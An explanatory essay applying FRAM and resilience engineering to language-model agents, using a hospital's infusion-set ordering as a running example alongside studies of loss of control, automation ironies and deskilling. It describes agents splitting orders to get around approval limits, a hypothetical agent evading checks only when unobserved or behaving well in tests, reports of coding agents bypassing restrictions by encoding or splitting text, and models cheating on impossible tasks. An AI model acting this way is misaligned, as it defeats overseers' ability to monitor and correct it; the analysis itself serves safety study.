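Suppose a flood in the warehouse of the ward's main supplier on Monday morning stops all its deliveries until the following Monday. The shelves hold 55 infusion sets at eight o'clock, and the record is correct. The ward uses 20 sets a day and needs 140 for the week, so it is 85 short and will run out on Wednesday afternoon.

At nine the agent sends its usual order, and the supplier's system returns a notice about the flood. A conventional program would repeat the order or stop, but the agent can read the notice, work out the shortage and write to the ward manager straight away. That gives the ward more than two days to act. The outcome then depends on what else the ward has available.

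| Adjustment | Effect in this example | What it requires | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn of the shortage | Two days' notice | A correct stock record | All of it |
| Buy from a second supplier | Up to 85 sets at £6 each | An open account, and approval above £500 | Place the order, if the hospital gives it access |
| Use a different kind of set | Depends on the product | Someone who knows whether it fits the pumps | Find candidates |
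| Borrow from the next ward | 40 sets | A nurse there who agrees, and someone to carry them | Suggest it to the manager |
| Use fewer sets | Five fewer a day from Tuesday | Doctors who can move some patients from drips to tablets | Suggest it to the manager |

If the agent relied on purchasing alone, it would have to buy all 85 sets from the second supplier for £510. That is just above its limit, so it might split the order to get around it. If the nurses borrow 40 sets and the doctors save 30 over six days, the ward needs only 15 more, which the agent can buy for £90 on its own authority. The doctors' change is like relaxing an autopilot's targets, because it reduces demand instead of increasing supply.

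The nurse on the next ward lends the sets because this ward lent her gloves last month and will probably help again. Woods's 2025 slides list such reciprocity, along with extensibility, among the needs of networks of people and software. The agent could send her a request if the hospital gave it her address. But it cannot check her shelves, carry the crate or return the favour on its own, so she would be relying on the nurses on whose behalf it asked.

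The hospital could change some of the limits in the table. It could open the second account beforehand, or let the agent exchange stock between wards under agreed rules. Either change would give the agent more capacity for manoeuvre. The doctors' decision is a different kind of limit because it depends on each patient's condition as well as on the number of sets left.

### How much do extra copies help in a surge?

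A hospital can also start more copies of an agent within minutes, faster than it can recruit and train clerks. Suppose 40 wards depend on the same supplier. Forty copies could search other suppliers' catalogues at once for every missing item, while a few clerks with telephones might still be working through the first wards on Wednesday. The hospital would gain capacity when its clerks are saturated. This and the agent's ability to continue where a fixed program stops are the strongest practical reasons to expect agents to help in a crisis.

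Copying an agent does not add staff or supplies, however. If 40 copies each send one purchasing manager three requests, and a request takes her ten minutes, she has 40 × 3 × 10 = 1,200 minutes of work, or 20 hours. The copies would extend their own wards' capacity by using up hers. They could also exhaust the stock. If the second supplier has 400 sets and every copy tries to buy 85, the first four wards get all they need, the fifth gets 60, and the other 35 get none. A single agent that divided the stock among all the wards would do better than 40 that competed for it.

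Software operations would be a good place to measure agents' net effect, because outages are frequent and both people and agents leave detailed records. Woods lists the skills that operators of critical services use when surprised: they recognise anomalies, coordinate across roles, stop failures from spreading, decide which functions to preserve and prepare to recover. Copies of an agent could search records for anomalies much faster than people. But deciding which customers should lose service first takes authority, which more copies do not provide. A useful comparison would include outages that no written response plan covered, and would count the time people spent checking the agents' work as well as the time the agents saved.

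### Woods's warning about literal-minded machines

Woods is sceptical for another reason. In his 2025 slides, he repeats a 1950 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener about literal-minded machines. Such a machine cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in, so it can do the right thing according to its model and still cause harm. Woods expects the consequences of such mistakes to grow as people give more authority to more capable machines.

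Suppose the flooded supplier's website keeps accepting orders and marks them as dispatched. The agent waits for Tuesday's delivery, which is correct given its data. The assistant who finds the loading bay empty at eight on Tuesday knows that the order has not arrived. If the agent also has authority over the second supplier's account, it might cancel a standing order there to avoid a surplus. The more authority the agent has, the more it could harm the ward by acting on false information.

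Woods supports his case with Rayo and colleagues' re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Automated systems sometimes overrode crews' attempts to correct a worsening situation. Some hid faults in other systems, and some compensated for a fault until the aircraft reached a state that was harder to recover from. Crews had to work out which systems were behaving incorrectly and reconfigure them, often with little time. In these cases, automation used up people's capacity for manoeuvre when they needed it most. But the study looked only at flights on which something had gone wrong, so it cannot show how often automation prevented trouble. Flight automation may also be a poor guide to how language models behave.

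People also act on false models, as the six physicians in the Danish spine clinic did when they sorted referrals. A language-model agent is less literal than the machines Wiener had in mind. If it has a way to receive an unexpected news report about a flood, it can read the report and question a "dispatched" status. The question is how readily it revises its picture when the evidence conflicts with it. On Tuesday morning the stock record will show 35 sets instead of 135. An agent that treats this as a clue can work out much of what the assistant saw, though an hour later than the assistant did.

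Woods's point about consequences also leaves out how often failures happen. Expected harm is the probability of a failure multiplied by its severity. If a more capable agent fails half as often, expected harm doubles when each failure is four times as severe, but falls by a quarter when each is only one and a half times as severe. The slides give no figures for either quantity in language-model agents. Woods wants designers to make agents good partners in shared work, for example by letting people see what each agent will do next.

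### Many copies of one model

Forty agents built on the same model can also be wrong in the same way. Because of sampling variation, they will not make identical decisions, so extra copies help to cancel out chance errors. They do not help with errors that the model makes consistently. If a hospital averages the estimates of *n* independent runs, the division of error that Hägele and colleagues use becomes

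Error = Bias² + Variance / *n*

Suppose the ward will need 140 sets in a week, but the model's estimates average 120 with a standard deviation of 10. The expected squared error of one estimate is 400 + 100 = 500. Averaging the estimates of ten copies reduces it only to 410, and averaging a thousand would still leave it above 400. The copies may share the 20-set shortfall because they all overlooked, for instance, a holiday that fills the ward with visitors' children.

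A shared blind spot is particularly damaging when units rely on their neighbours. Suppose each ward's agent has a one-in-ten chance of missing the signs that a supplier is about to fail. If the misses are independent, about four of the 40 wards will be unprepared, and the other 36 can lend them supplies. If all the agents miss exactly the same signs, every ward is prepared nine times out of ten, but the tenth time no ward is prepared and none has supplies to lend. The average number of unprepared wards is four in both cases.

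Real agents probably fall between these extremes. If *p* is the chance that one agent misses the signs and *ρ* is the correlation between two agents' misses, the chance that both miss them is

P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1, this is 1 per cent when the misses are independent, 5.5 per cent when *ρ* is 0.5, and 10 per cent when they always coincide. A hospital could estimate *ρ* by giving many copies of an agent the same misleading supplier notices and recording which ones each copy missed. Repeating the test with agents built on different models would show how much variety helps. Models from different companies may still miss some of the same notices if they were trained on similar text.

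Copies also depend on the same services. Woods cites the outage at Amazon's cloud business on 20 October 2025, when one failure took down critical services for many apparently unrelated users. If the company that runs the agents' model has an outage in the week of the flood, all 40 wards lose their agents at once. Running several models through different providers reduces this risk but requires maintaining more than one system. Clerks share rules and habits too, but all 40 are unlikely to be absent on the same morning, and one of them might live near the flooded warehouse.

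## How should an agent be entered in a FRAM model?

An analyst who adds a language-model agent to a FRAM model must decide how much the agent's Output varies, because FRAM assumes by default that software does not vary significantly. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) faced this decision in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, when they modelled a coding agent at work inside an AI company. They used FRAM to ask whether ordinary variation could lead to *loss of control* even if every safeguard worked as designed. Loss of control here means that people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes to the company's software in time to prevent serious harm.

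### Six functions in an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues based the model's hypothetical company on safety policies, risk reports and other documents that AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have published, and on regulations and research. They gave it four foreground functions and two background functions.

| Function | Carried out by | Main Outputs | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
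| *To develop software using an AI agent* | A developer | Task description; approval of single steps; request to add the finished code | Foreground |
| *To generate and execute code changes* | The agent and the software that runs it | New code with an explanation; logs | Foreground |
| *To integrate changes into the codebase* | Automated checks, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer | Code in the company's shared software | Foreground |
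| *To monitor and oversee agent activity* | Monitoring models and human analysts | A risk score | Foreground |
| *To provide development infrastructure and compute* | Platform engineers | Computing power; access to files and networks; logging | Background |
| *To set and maintain policies, permissions, and constraints* | Safety and security staff, managers | The agent's standing instructions and permissions; review requirements; alert thresholds | Background |

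The agent's code enters the company's shared software, its *codebase*, only through the integration function. A reviewer there bases one decision on the developer's request, the agent's code and explanation, the review requirements and the risk score. The risk score may come too late, because Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring that examines an agent's session after it has ended. The policies guide all four foreground functions, so if the company relaxes them, it weakens every safeguard in the model at once.

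### Four ways to lose control without a failure

Carlucci and colleagues then asked what would happen if several upstream functions simultaneously produced Outputs that were only "acceptable", meaning usable with some adjustment. They described four patterns.

*Correlated control drift* is a gradual loosening of several safeguards together. Staff grant exceptions to the agent's permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements while the number of code changes grows. Each decision is reasonable, but staff make them all under the same pressure for output and with the same growing trust in the agent. Safeguards that should back each other up then begin to miss the same problems. Heavier use of agents makes this worse if the number of people checking them stays the same. According to an Anthropic document that Carlucci and colleagues cite,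 human review covers roughly thirty summaries of agent activity a week. To model this pattern, Carlucci and colleagues moved the policies from the background to the foreground, because policies that stay constant during one coding task can change over several months.

*Model swap discontinuity* is a sudden change in how an agent's behavior varies when the company upgrades its model. The monitoring still fits the old model, and this mismatch could be greatest if staff start using the new model before the company has finished testing it.

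*Codebase saturation* results from a feedback loop. The agent reads existing code before it writes more, so the code it wrote last month influences what it writes today. The agent also writes a growing share of the tests and documentation that reviewers use to recognise mistakes. If it consistently leaves out a security check, the tests may eventually pass code without it. Something similar could happen on the ward if the hospital recalculated its minimum stock levels every year from the agent's orders.

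In *rationale-anchored review*, the reviewer receives the agent's code and explanation together. After reading the explanation, the reviewer tends to confirm that the code does what the agent described instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this would affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time. On the ward, a note reading "combined to save a delivery charge" might similarly lead the manager to check the saving and overlook the delay.

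In developing this model, Carlucci and colleagues had to override the assumption that technological functions vary little. They suggest that FRAM may benefit from a formal extension for functions that are neither traditionally technological nor human, but they don't specify what the extension should contain.

### The patterns are still hypotheses

FRAM is meant to describe work as done, which normally requires observing or interviewing the people who do it. Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, so by their own account they modelled work as imagined. A real company might review all its permission exceptions every month without saying so publicly, which would make correlated control drift less likely there.

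A language model also helped to identify the couplings and suggested candidate patterns. Carlucci and colleagues warn that this can skew which patterns an analyst considers. They discarded some of their early candidates, but relied on judgement rather than data to do so. One candidate, in which data left the company through side effects of the agent's work, proved unrealistic under the safeguards they had assumed. Another amounted to ordinary software quality management. They expect that other analysts would draw a different model from the same documents, and they do not estimate how likely or severe any pattern is.

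A company with access to its own records could test some of the patterns. To look for correlated drift, it could track the number and age of permission exceptions, the number of code changes per reviewer, and the quality of a sample of reviews. To test rationale-anchored review, it could plant the same faults in several pieces of code, give half the reviewers the code with the agent's explanation and the other half only the code, and compare how many faults each group found.

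### Four ways to enter the ward's agent

The ward's analyst has an easier task because she can observe the work. She wants to enter the function *to order supplies* so her model can reproduce the shortage. That Tuesday, the record showed 45 infusion sets but the shelves held 35, and the agent waited until four o'clock to save a delivery charge. She could label the function technological and override the default, label it human, invent a new type for agents, or leave out the type and describe the variation herself.

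The choice of function type affects what FRAM's software shows the analyst. *Instructions for use of the FRAM Model Visualiser (FMV)* (Hollnagel and Hill, 2020) explains that the program lists possible sources of variability for each type as a memory aid. Once the analyst has set a type, she can mark the Output as early, late or imprecise, and a wave symbol appears on the function in the diagram.

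The analyst could enter the agent as a **technological function** and override the default for how much it varies. If she marks its Output as "too late", readers of the diagram will see that the ordering can vary. The technological list also includes faulty sensors, which could lead her to consider the nurse's count, because the agent acts on a wrong stock record much as a thermostat acts on a faulty sensor's reading. But nothing in the list would lead her to the delivery charge. The handbook also assumes that a machine's potential variability becomes actual only under abnormal conditions, and the Tuesday of the shortage was an ordinary day. If she overrides only the default for how much the agent varies, she may still leave the late order out of her model of a normal week.

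If the agent is labelled **human**, the analyst expects variation on ordinary days. The list for this label includes expectations, standards and commercial considerations, so she would probably ask about cost and find the delivery charge. She would waste some time on fatigue and illness, which is harmless. Assuming that the agent has the same safeguards as a clerk would be worse. A clerk who walked past the shelves that morning might have noticed that 45 was too high, and the nurses would have complained to him after the first shortage. Carlucci and colleagues point out that their coding agent lacks the social accountability and awareness of its surroundings that limit people's variation. The label could also mislead an analyst who models all 40 wards, because forty copies of one agent may share habits that would differ among forty clerks.

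**A new type for agents.** A fourth type could have its own list of sources of variability, such as the wording of the agent's instructions, its tools and permissions, missing approvals, the record of earlier steps, and the model version. The analyst would then be more likely to ask whether the instruction to keep costs reasonable had encouraged the agent to wait. Analysts who used the same list could also compare their results. Hollnagel and Hill's manual has no such type, but adding one to the software would be easy.

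Choosing the new type's default variability would be harder. On the impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol usually cheated and Claude Opus 5.5 never did, so a default that suited one would be wrong for the other. An agent that only copies a figure from one form to another may hardly vary at all. A single default could therefore overstate some agents' variability, just as FRAM's default understates that of software.

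The analyst could instead enter the agent with **no type but a written profile** of how its Output depends on its circumstances. Suppose test runs have shown that the agent behaves as follows at its nine o'clock run.

| Recorded stock | Can waiting save a delivery charge? | Expected Output |
|---|---|---|
| 60 sets or more | Either | No order |
| 40 to 59 | Yes | Order at four |
| 40 to 59 | No | Order at nine |
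| Below 40 | Either | Order at nine |

The limit is 40 because goods ordered from the supplier at four arrive on the second morning, and the ward uses 40 sets in those two days. The agent orders at nine if the record correctly shows 35 sets, but waits if it shows 45. If the nurse counts ten too many and there is a saving to be made, the ward will therefore run out whenever the shelves really hold 30 to 39 sets on the morning the agent decides. The analyst could not work this out from any of the three labels.

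In the software that Hollnagel and Hill describe, an analyst can't mark an Output as variable while the type is "undefined", and changing the type back to "undefined" removes the wave symbol. She would have to put the profile in the function's free-text description, which a colleague glancing at the diagram might miss. Later FRAM software, described in the preprint *Complex Systems Modelling* (2024), lets users attach their own data fields to a function and add formulas that choose between Outputs. In one example, the formula chooses Plan A if at least 70 units of material are available and Plan B otherwise. The ward's table has the same form. The software can also draw random values, so the analyst could have the agent wait in nine runs out of ten if her tests showed that.

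A written profile takes more work than a label, and it covers only the conditions the analyst thought to test. If she never tested an automatic reply from an absent manager, the profile will omit that the agent splits orders when it receives one. She can reduce this problem by going through both the human and the technological lists before planning the tests. The profile should also include the date, the agent's instructions and the model version, because a change in any of them could make it wrong.

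For the ward, the written profile is the best of the four options because it is the only one that records when the agent will be late. Carlucci and colleagues came close to this approach when they used FRAM's aspects in the usual way but separately described how and why each foreground function's Output could vary. If other analysts published profiles of their agents, they could find out whether agents have enough in common to justify a fourth type.

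### A mixture of all three defaults

Even a good profile of the agent's daily behaviour leaves out one kind of change. The FRAM default that fits the agent's ordering also depends on which change the analyst examines.

| Change in the agent's ordering | How often | How large | Closest default |
|---|---|---|---|
| It meets an obstacle or new information during a run | Possibly several times a day, within seconds | Large | Human |
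| The provider or the hospital replaces its model | Perhaps a few times a year | Possibly large, and the same on every ward | Organisational |
| It repeats a simple task under steady conditions | Seldom | Small | Technological |

Hollnagel gives human functions a high frequency because people react promptly to changes, especially to other people. The agent reacts promptly too, and can read a flood notice and write to the ward manager within the same minute. Its possible responses also vary widely, from an ordinary order to a split order or a search for another supplier.

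Replacing a model is more like changing a purchasing policy. It may happen rarely, but it can affect all the wards on the same day. The difference between versions can be large. In the game-software tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved about ten times as many tasks on every attempt as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models may differ less at ordering infusion sets, but a hospital would have to test them to find out.

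An agent can be nearly as steady as a conventional machine on some routine work. An analyst who had seen only the desktop tasks that Astra completed on every attempt would have good reason to keep FRAM's default for technological functions.

Carlucci and colleagues describe part of this mixture. They say the coding agent varies as often and as widely as a person, but at a machine's speed and scale. They also argue that very fast output encourages developers and reviewers downstream to trust the agent too readily and check its work less.

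The analyst should keep the agent's daily variation separate from a change of model, because a change of model can affect every ward at once. Suppose that, on days when waiting would save a delivery charge, the old model waits in 10 per cent of runs and the new one in 50 per cent. If all 40 wards face such a day, the expected number of late orders rises from four to 20 as soon as the hospital switches models. Suppose instead that 40 clerks wait as often as the old model, and each month the hospital replaces one of them with a clerk who waits as often as the new model. The expected number then rises by 0.4 a month and takes 40 months to reach 20, which gives the supplier and the nurses more than three years to notice and adapt.

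Hollnagel explains the success of everyday work partly by this kind of adaptation. In a stable workplace, he writes, people's adjustments come to match one another over time. The nurses may keep only a small reserve of infusion sets because they have learned that the agent seldom waits. A new model could make that reserve too small on every ward at once, leaving no ward with sets to lend. Even a better model could cause trouble for a while. If it ordered earlier than the old one, deliveries might arrive before the assistant had cleared space for them.

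The analyst can represent a change of language model without a new function type. She can add a background function, *to supply the model*, and make its Output, the current version, a Resource of *to order supplies*. FRAM's Resources include things that a function needs but does not use up, such as the competence to take a machine apart in Hollnagel's example, and the model version plays a similar role in ordering. The analyst can assume that this Output stays constant during a one-week study, but for a year-long study she would move the function to the foreground and ask who decides on an upgrade, how much notice the wards get, and whether anyone repeats the tests.

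In the coding study, Carlucci and colleagues describe what happens after a language model is swapped, but none of their six functions has the language model as an Output. They deliberately left out many details to keep the FRAM model simple. Adding a function that outputs the language model would help an analyst ask why the monitoring was not ready for the new model, instead of treating the swap as something that just happens.

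### Are the types only labels?

A defender of FRAM could reply that this dispute is only about labels. Hollnagel keeps the three types mainly for practical reasons. *Complex Systems Modelling* calls functions "agent agnostic", where "agent" means any performer. ICAO introduces the three types with the word "Originally" and adds that analysts can now describe a function's behaviour more precisely with their own data. The couplings between functions don't depend on the types. For example, the stock record is an Input to the ordering whether a clerk or a language-model agent reads it.

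The coding study supports much of this defence. Carlucci and colleagues report that their methods needed little adaptation, and the agent fitted into FRAM's six aspects without difficulty. But overriding the default, which treats the agent as stable, mattered for about half of their results. Under the default, they could still have found codebase saturation, because it depends on a consistent bias, which a perfectly stable agent could have. They could also have found most of correlated control drift, because people loosen the controls. Two other patterns would have been much harder to find. If the agent's way of varying never changed, an upgrade could not leave the monitoring out of date, as happens in model swap discontinuity. And if the agent's code were always precise, reviewers who trusted its explanations would do no harm.

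Analysts also use the types to predict how functions will vary. In the first paper of the *Proceedings of the 20th International Overture Workshop* (Macedo and Pierce, 2022), Tomohiro Oda and colleagues use FRAM to help plan new software. They classify activities by who or what performs them, and write that human activities often depart from the plan more than technological ones, and organisational activities may depart even further.

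One of their examples adds an automatic style checker to a code review process. The checker reports suspicious code, and a quality control team uses the reports to decide what a human reviewer should look at. If a company later replaced the checker with a language model like the AI reviewer in the coding study, the diagram would look the same and the function would still be labelled technological. But a conventional checker gives the same report on the same code, whereas the new reviewer might report a fault in one run and miss it in the next. It might also miss the same faults as the agent that wrote the code, as Carlucci and colleagues warn. An analyst who relied on the label would not look for either problem.

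So the objection is right about FRAM's structure, but FRAM's defaults have more effect than the objection implies. A small change to the handbook would remove most of the difficulty. It could require analysts not to assume that a function carried out by a language model is either stable or variable, and to record their evidence for whichever they enter. An analyst with no evidence would have to leave the question open, which would at least show her colleagues what she had not yet tested.

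### Performers who are not trying to do the work well

A better default would not help with an agent that works against its supervisors. Hollnagel explains success and failure in the same way because he assumes that whoever does the work is aiming for a result that others can accept. *Where the rubber meets the road*, a paper that applies FRAM to clinical guidelines, likewise describes staff whose adjustments count as errors only in hindsight. Neither account covers someone who wants the work to go wrong or wants to avoid control.

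FRAM assumes that variability comes from people and systems doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately adapted its behaviour to escape monitoring would violate that assumption, and Carlucci and colleagues name this as a limit of their study. None of their four patterns requires such an agent, so the limit does not undermine them.

The assumption affects how an analyst estimates the chance that two variations will coincide. Suppose the hospital's purchasing office adds up each ward's orders on nine days out of ten, to find split orders, and the agent splits an order on one day out of ten. If the two are independent, a split order escapes the check on

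0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

of all days, or three or four times a year. An agent that could tell when the office was not checking, and that wanted to avoid discovery, could split orders only on those days. It would split them no more often than before, but every one would escape, about 36 a year. Functional resonance comes from interactions that nobody intended. In this case the agent would be producing the coincidence on purpose.

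The same coincidence can have an innocent cause. On a public holiday, the ward manager may be away and the purchasing office closed. An agent that splits orders because it can't get approval will then do so mostly on unchecked days, even if the checks have no effect on it. To separate the two explanations, the analyst could run the agent in the test copy of the ward's systems, keeping the manager available in every run and changing only whether the agent can see that the office is checking orders. If the agent split more orders when it saw no check, its behaviour would depend on supervision itself.

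However, a strategic agent might recognise the test copy and behave well there. This is a deeper problem for FRAM than a wrong default, because the method depends on observing ordinary work. If a performer changes its behaviour when watched, more observation can make the analyst more confident in a false model. New safeguards may also not work as she expects. A second check would catch more of the orders that a well-meaning agent splits, but a strategic agent could learn to avoid that check too.

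FRAM can represent most workarounds. When the ward's agent splits an order because nobody can approve it, it breaks a rule to keep the ward supplied, and the analyst can observe the condition it is responding to. Some of the conduct in the documents behind the coding study is harder to represent. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI's monitors flagged its internal coding agents for getting round restrictions by means such as encoding text, splitting up what they sent or calling other copies of the same model. Those agents may only have been trying to finish a blocked task. But an agent that encodes a command to get it past a filter has adapted to the safeguard as well as to the task, and FRAM cannot distinguish a one-off workaround from a continuing effort to avoid control.

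People can break the assumption too. A clerk who takes bribes from a supplier may keep the shelves full and the records tidy, and an analyst who interviewed him about his daily adjustments would probably learn nothing about the bribes. This is why hospitals use auditors and divide financial duties among several people, rather than expecting a study of everyday work to uncover fraud.

Carlucci and colleagues also applied Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson helped to develop and which can include such cases. The analyst models a workplace as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback, then asks how each command could lead to harm, for example if it comes too late or not at all. The possible causes that Carlucci and colleagues list include a source that sends false feedback and a process that detects an approaching shutdown and acts before it takes effect.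 The analyst doesn't have to assume good faith, because a false report is dangerous whether the agent made a mistake or wanted to deceive.

The hospital can't use STPA to estimate how likely deception is, but STPA can help it find the points where the ward depends entirely on the agent's reports. If the agent writes the only summary of the day's spending, for instance, the manager has no way to notice a false one. The hospital could have the purchasing office take the figures directly from the supplier's invoices instead.

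## What do people lose when agents take over everyday adjustments?

A hospital that hands its ordering to an agent still needs people who can do the ordering when the agent cannot. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how automating the easy parts of a job in factories and aircraft can make the remaining parts harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operators, who must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

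Even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. The skills needed to take over also fade without use. Experienced operators change a process with few actions, and its output moves smoothly to the new level, while beginners make the output swing above and below the target. After a long period of only monitoring, experienced operators may perform like beginners. They also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has already gone wrong.

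People who must step in for an agent also lack an up-to-date picture of the work. Operators who ran a plant by hand came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must take over suddenly has no time for that. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The ward could likewise rely on earlier skills for as long as it has nurses who remember how the clerk dealt with a missing delivery.

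### What changes when the machine also handles the small problems

Conventional automation passes many small problems on to people. Bainbridge notes that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience controlling the process in their normal work. The ward's older type of reordering program would have given staff this kind of practice, because it would have stopped whenever an item was out of stock, leaving somebody to ring the supplier or find a substitute. The agent can read the out-of-stock notice and find the substitute itself.

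Dealing with small supply problems gives hospital staff practice in working around shortages and helps them notice which suppliers are becoming unreliable. It also gives nurses a reason to talk to suppliers and to the next ward. Because the hospital has to employ enough people to handle these problems, staff have time to spare on quiet days. An agent that takes over this work could reduce the staff's practice, their knowledge of suppliers, their contact with others and their spare time.

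Suppose the ward has 300 supply problems a year and 20 nurses share them equally, so each nurse handles 15. If the agent solves 95 per cent, only 15 are left for the whole ward, and many nurses will handle none. Those 15 will probably be harder than average, since they are the ones the agent could not solve.

### Losing practice

Some of the most direct evidence comes from hospitals. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on or off. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The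 same 19 doctors performed the examinations in both periods, and each had experience of more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The software may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching. In the second period, doctors who had the software on found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations,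 which is also below the earlier 28.4 per cent, although the difference could be chance. Haste would lower detection rates both with and without the software, but so would a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for.

Three months is also a short time to forget skills learned over 2,000 examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors came to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it. If so, they lost attention rather than skill and might regain it quickly. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, finds "a reassuring signal" in another study, which ran for three years at one centre with detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms. Both findings could be right if doctors are less attentive for the first few months but still learn from the software in the long run.

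A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence about people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI chat assistant for help. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. According to a summary by Anthropic, where the researchers worked, the group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. The group with the assistant did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

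Shen and Tamkin attribute the gap to errors. The programmers without the assistant ran into more of them and had to fix them alone, which taught them how the library behaves. This supports the idea that small obstacles give people practice, although the experiment did not vary the number of errors separately.

How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four participants who let it write all the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. Two who had it write the code and then asked questions about that code scored 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own way of working, so the ones who asked good questions may have learned more anyway.

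Later studies also link the loss to how people use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with help on request, then without it. Those who had requested help did worse in the last phase, and people requested help more often when it cost them less. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records suggested more reliance on AI improved more slowly, unless they were linked to teams for major contests that prohibit AI. The paper explains this exception by proposing that people who reach those contests use AI to add to their practice rather than replace it.

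Most of the people studied chose when to ask for help. A ward nurse has no such choice when an agent deals with a shortage before she hears of it. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use agents than when they use a chat assistant, because thinking about what to ask helps them learn.

### Losing sight of strain

Bainbridge writes that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by cancelling each change, so nobody notices a trend until it is beyond control.

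Suppose the hospital lets the agent decide how early to order infusion sets. The ward still uses 20 a day and orders 100 at a time, with only one order open at once. Over several months, the supplier's delivery time rises from one day to five. The table compares a fixed rule of ordering when 60 sets are left with an agent that orders earlier as deliveries slow.

| Delivery time | Sets left on arrival under the fixed rule | Stock at which the agent orders | Sets left on arrival with the agent |
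|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 days | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| 3 days | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| 4 days | None for the last day | 120 | 40 |
| 5 days | None for the last two days | 140 | 40 |

Under the fixed rule, the nurses would see emptier shelves as soon as deliveries took two days, and somebody would probably ring the supplier. With the agent, the shelves look the same throughout. But 100 sets last only five days, so the agent cannot adjust further. If deliveries slow to six days, the reserve shrinks by 20 sets with each order, and the ward runs out while waiting for the third order. The nurses have only eleven days between the first unusually empty shelf and the shortage, although the supplier has been in trouble for months.

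The agent helped the ward, because the fixed rule would have led to a shortage at four days if nobody had reacted. A clerk might also have ordered earlier, but he would have known he was doing it, and the nurses would probably have heard him complain about the supplier.

Such a process can end as it did on some of the flights that Rayo and colleagues re-analysed, where automation compensated for a fault until recovery was harder. In the findings that Woods lists, crews could miss hidden changes in what the automation was doing and could be unsure which system had authority over what. Control then came back to people in "bumpy, large, and late" transfers. Similarly, the ward manager might learn in one day that her supplier has been failing since the spring, that the agent has been ordering at 140 sets instead of 60, and that the shelves will be empty tomorrow.

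Pilots may also hesitate to take control. SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation* describes pilots who are fully confident only when all the automation is on, so they are reluctant to reduce it even when something abnormal happens. A late handover is less dangerous on a ward, which usually has days to react rather than seconds, but it still leaves less time to find another supplier or borrow from the next ward.

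### Losing spare time

When work runs smoothly, spare time looks like waste. Suppose each nurse has 60 spare minutes on an ordinary shift, and the agent saves her another 40 by handling supply work. The hospital sees 100 spare minutes and gives her 60 minutes of other work. She still has 40 minutes left on an ordinary day, so nobody notices a problem. When the agent is out of service, the supply work takes up those 40 minutes and she has no spare time, whereas she would have had 60 minutes before the hospital had an agent.

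Software companies provide the best records of how faster work affects the people who handle it next. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. The measure was the number of *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to the company's code that colleagues can review before they are added. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

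Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Part of this rise was company-wide. When He and colleagues compared developers only with colleagues in the same month, they attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Reviewers, however, had to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

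People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and left written review comments on 21 per cent, down from 39 per cent. Together with the growth in volume, these shares give a rough picture of how the work changed.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
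| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

So about nine times as many changes went through without human review. Automated reviewers covered much of the difference, and by the end they examined 84 per cent of all pull requests. The typical human reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had little spare time for careful work even before the increase, and handled the extra changes by reviewing each one less closely. But He and colleagues did not measure spare time, and a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to add.

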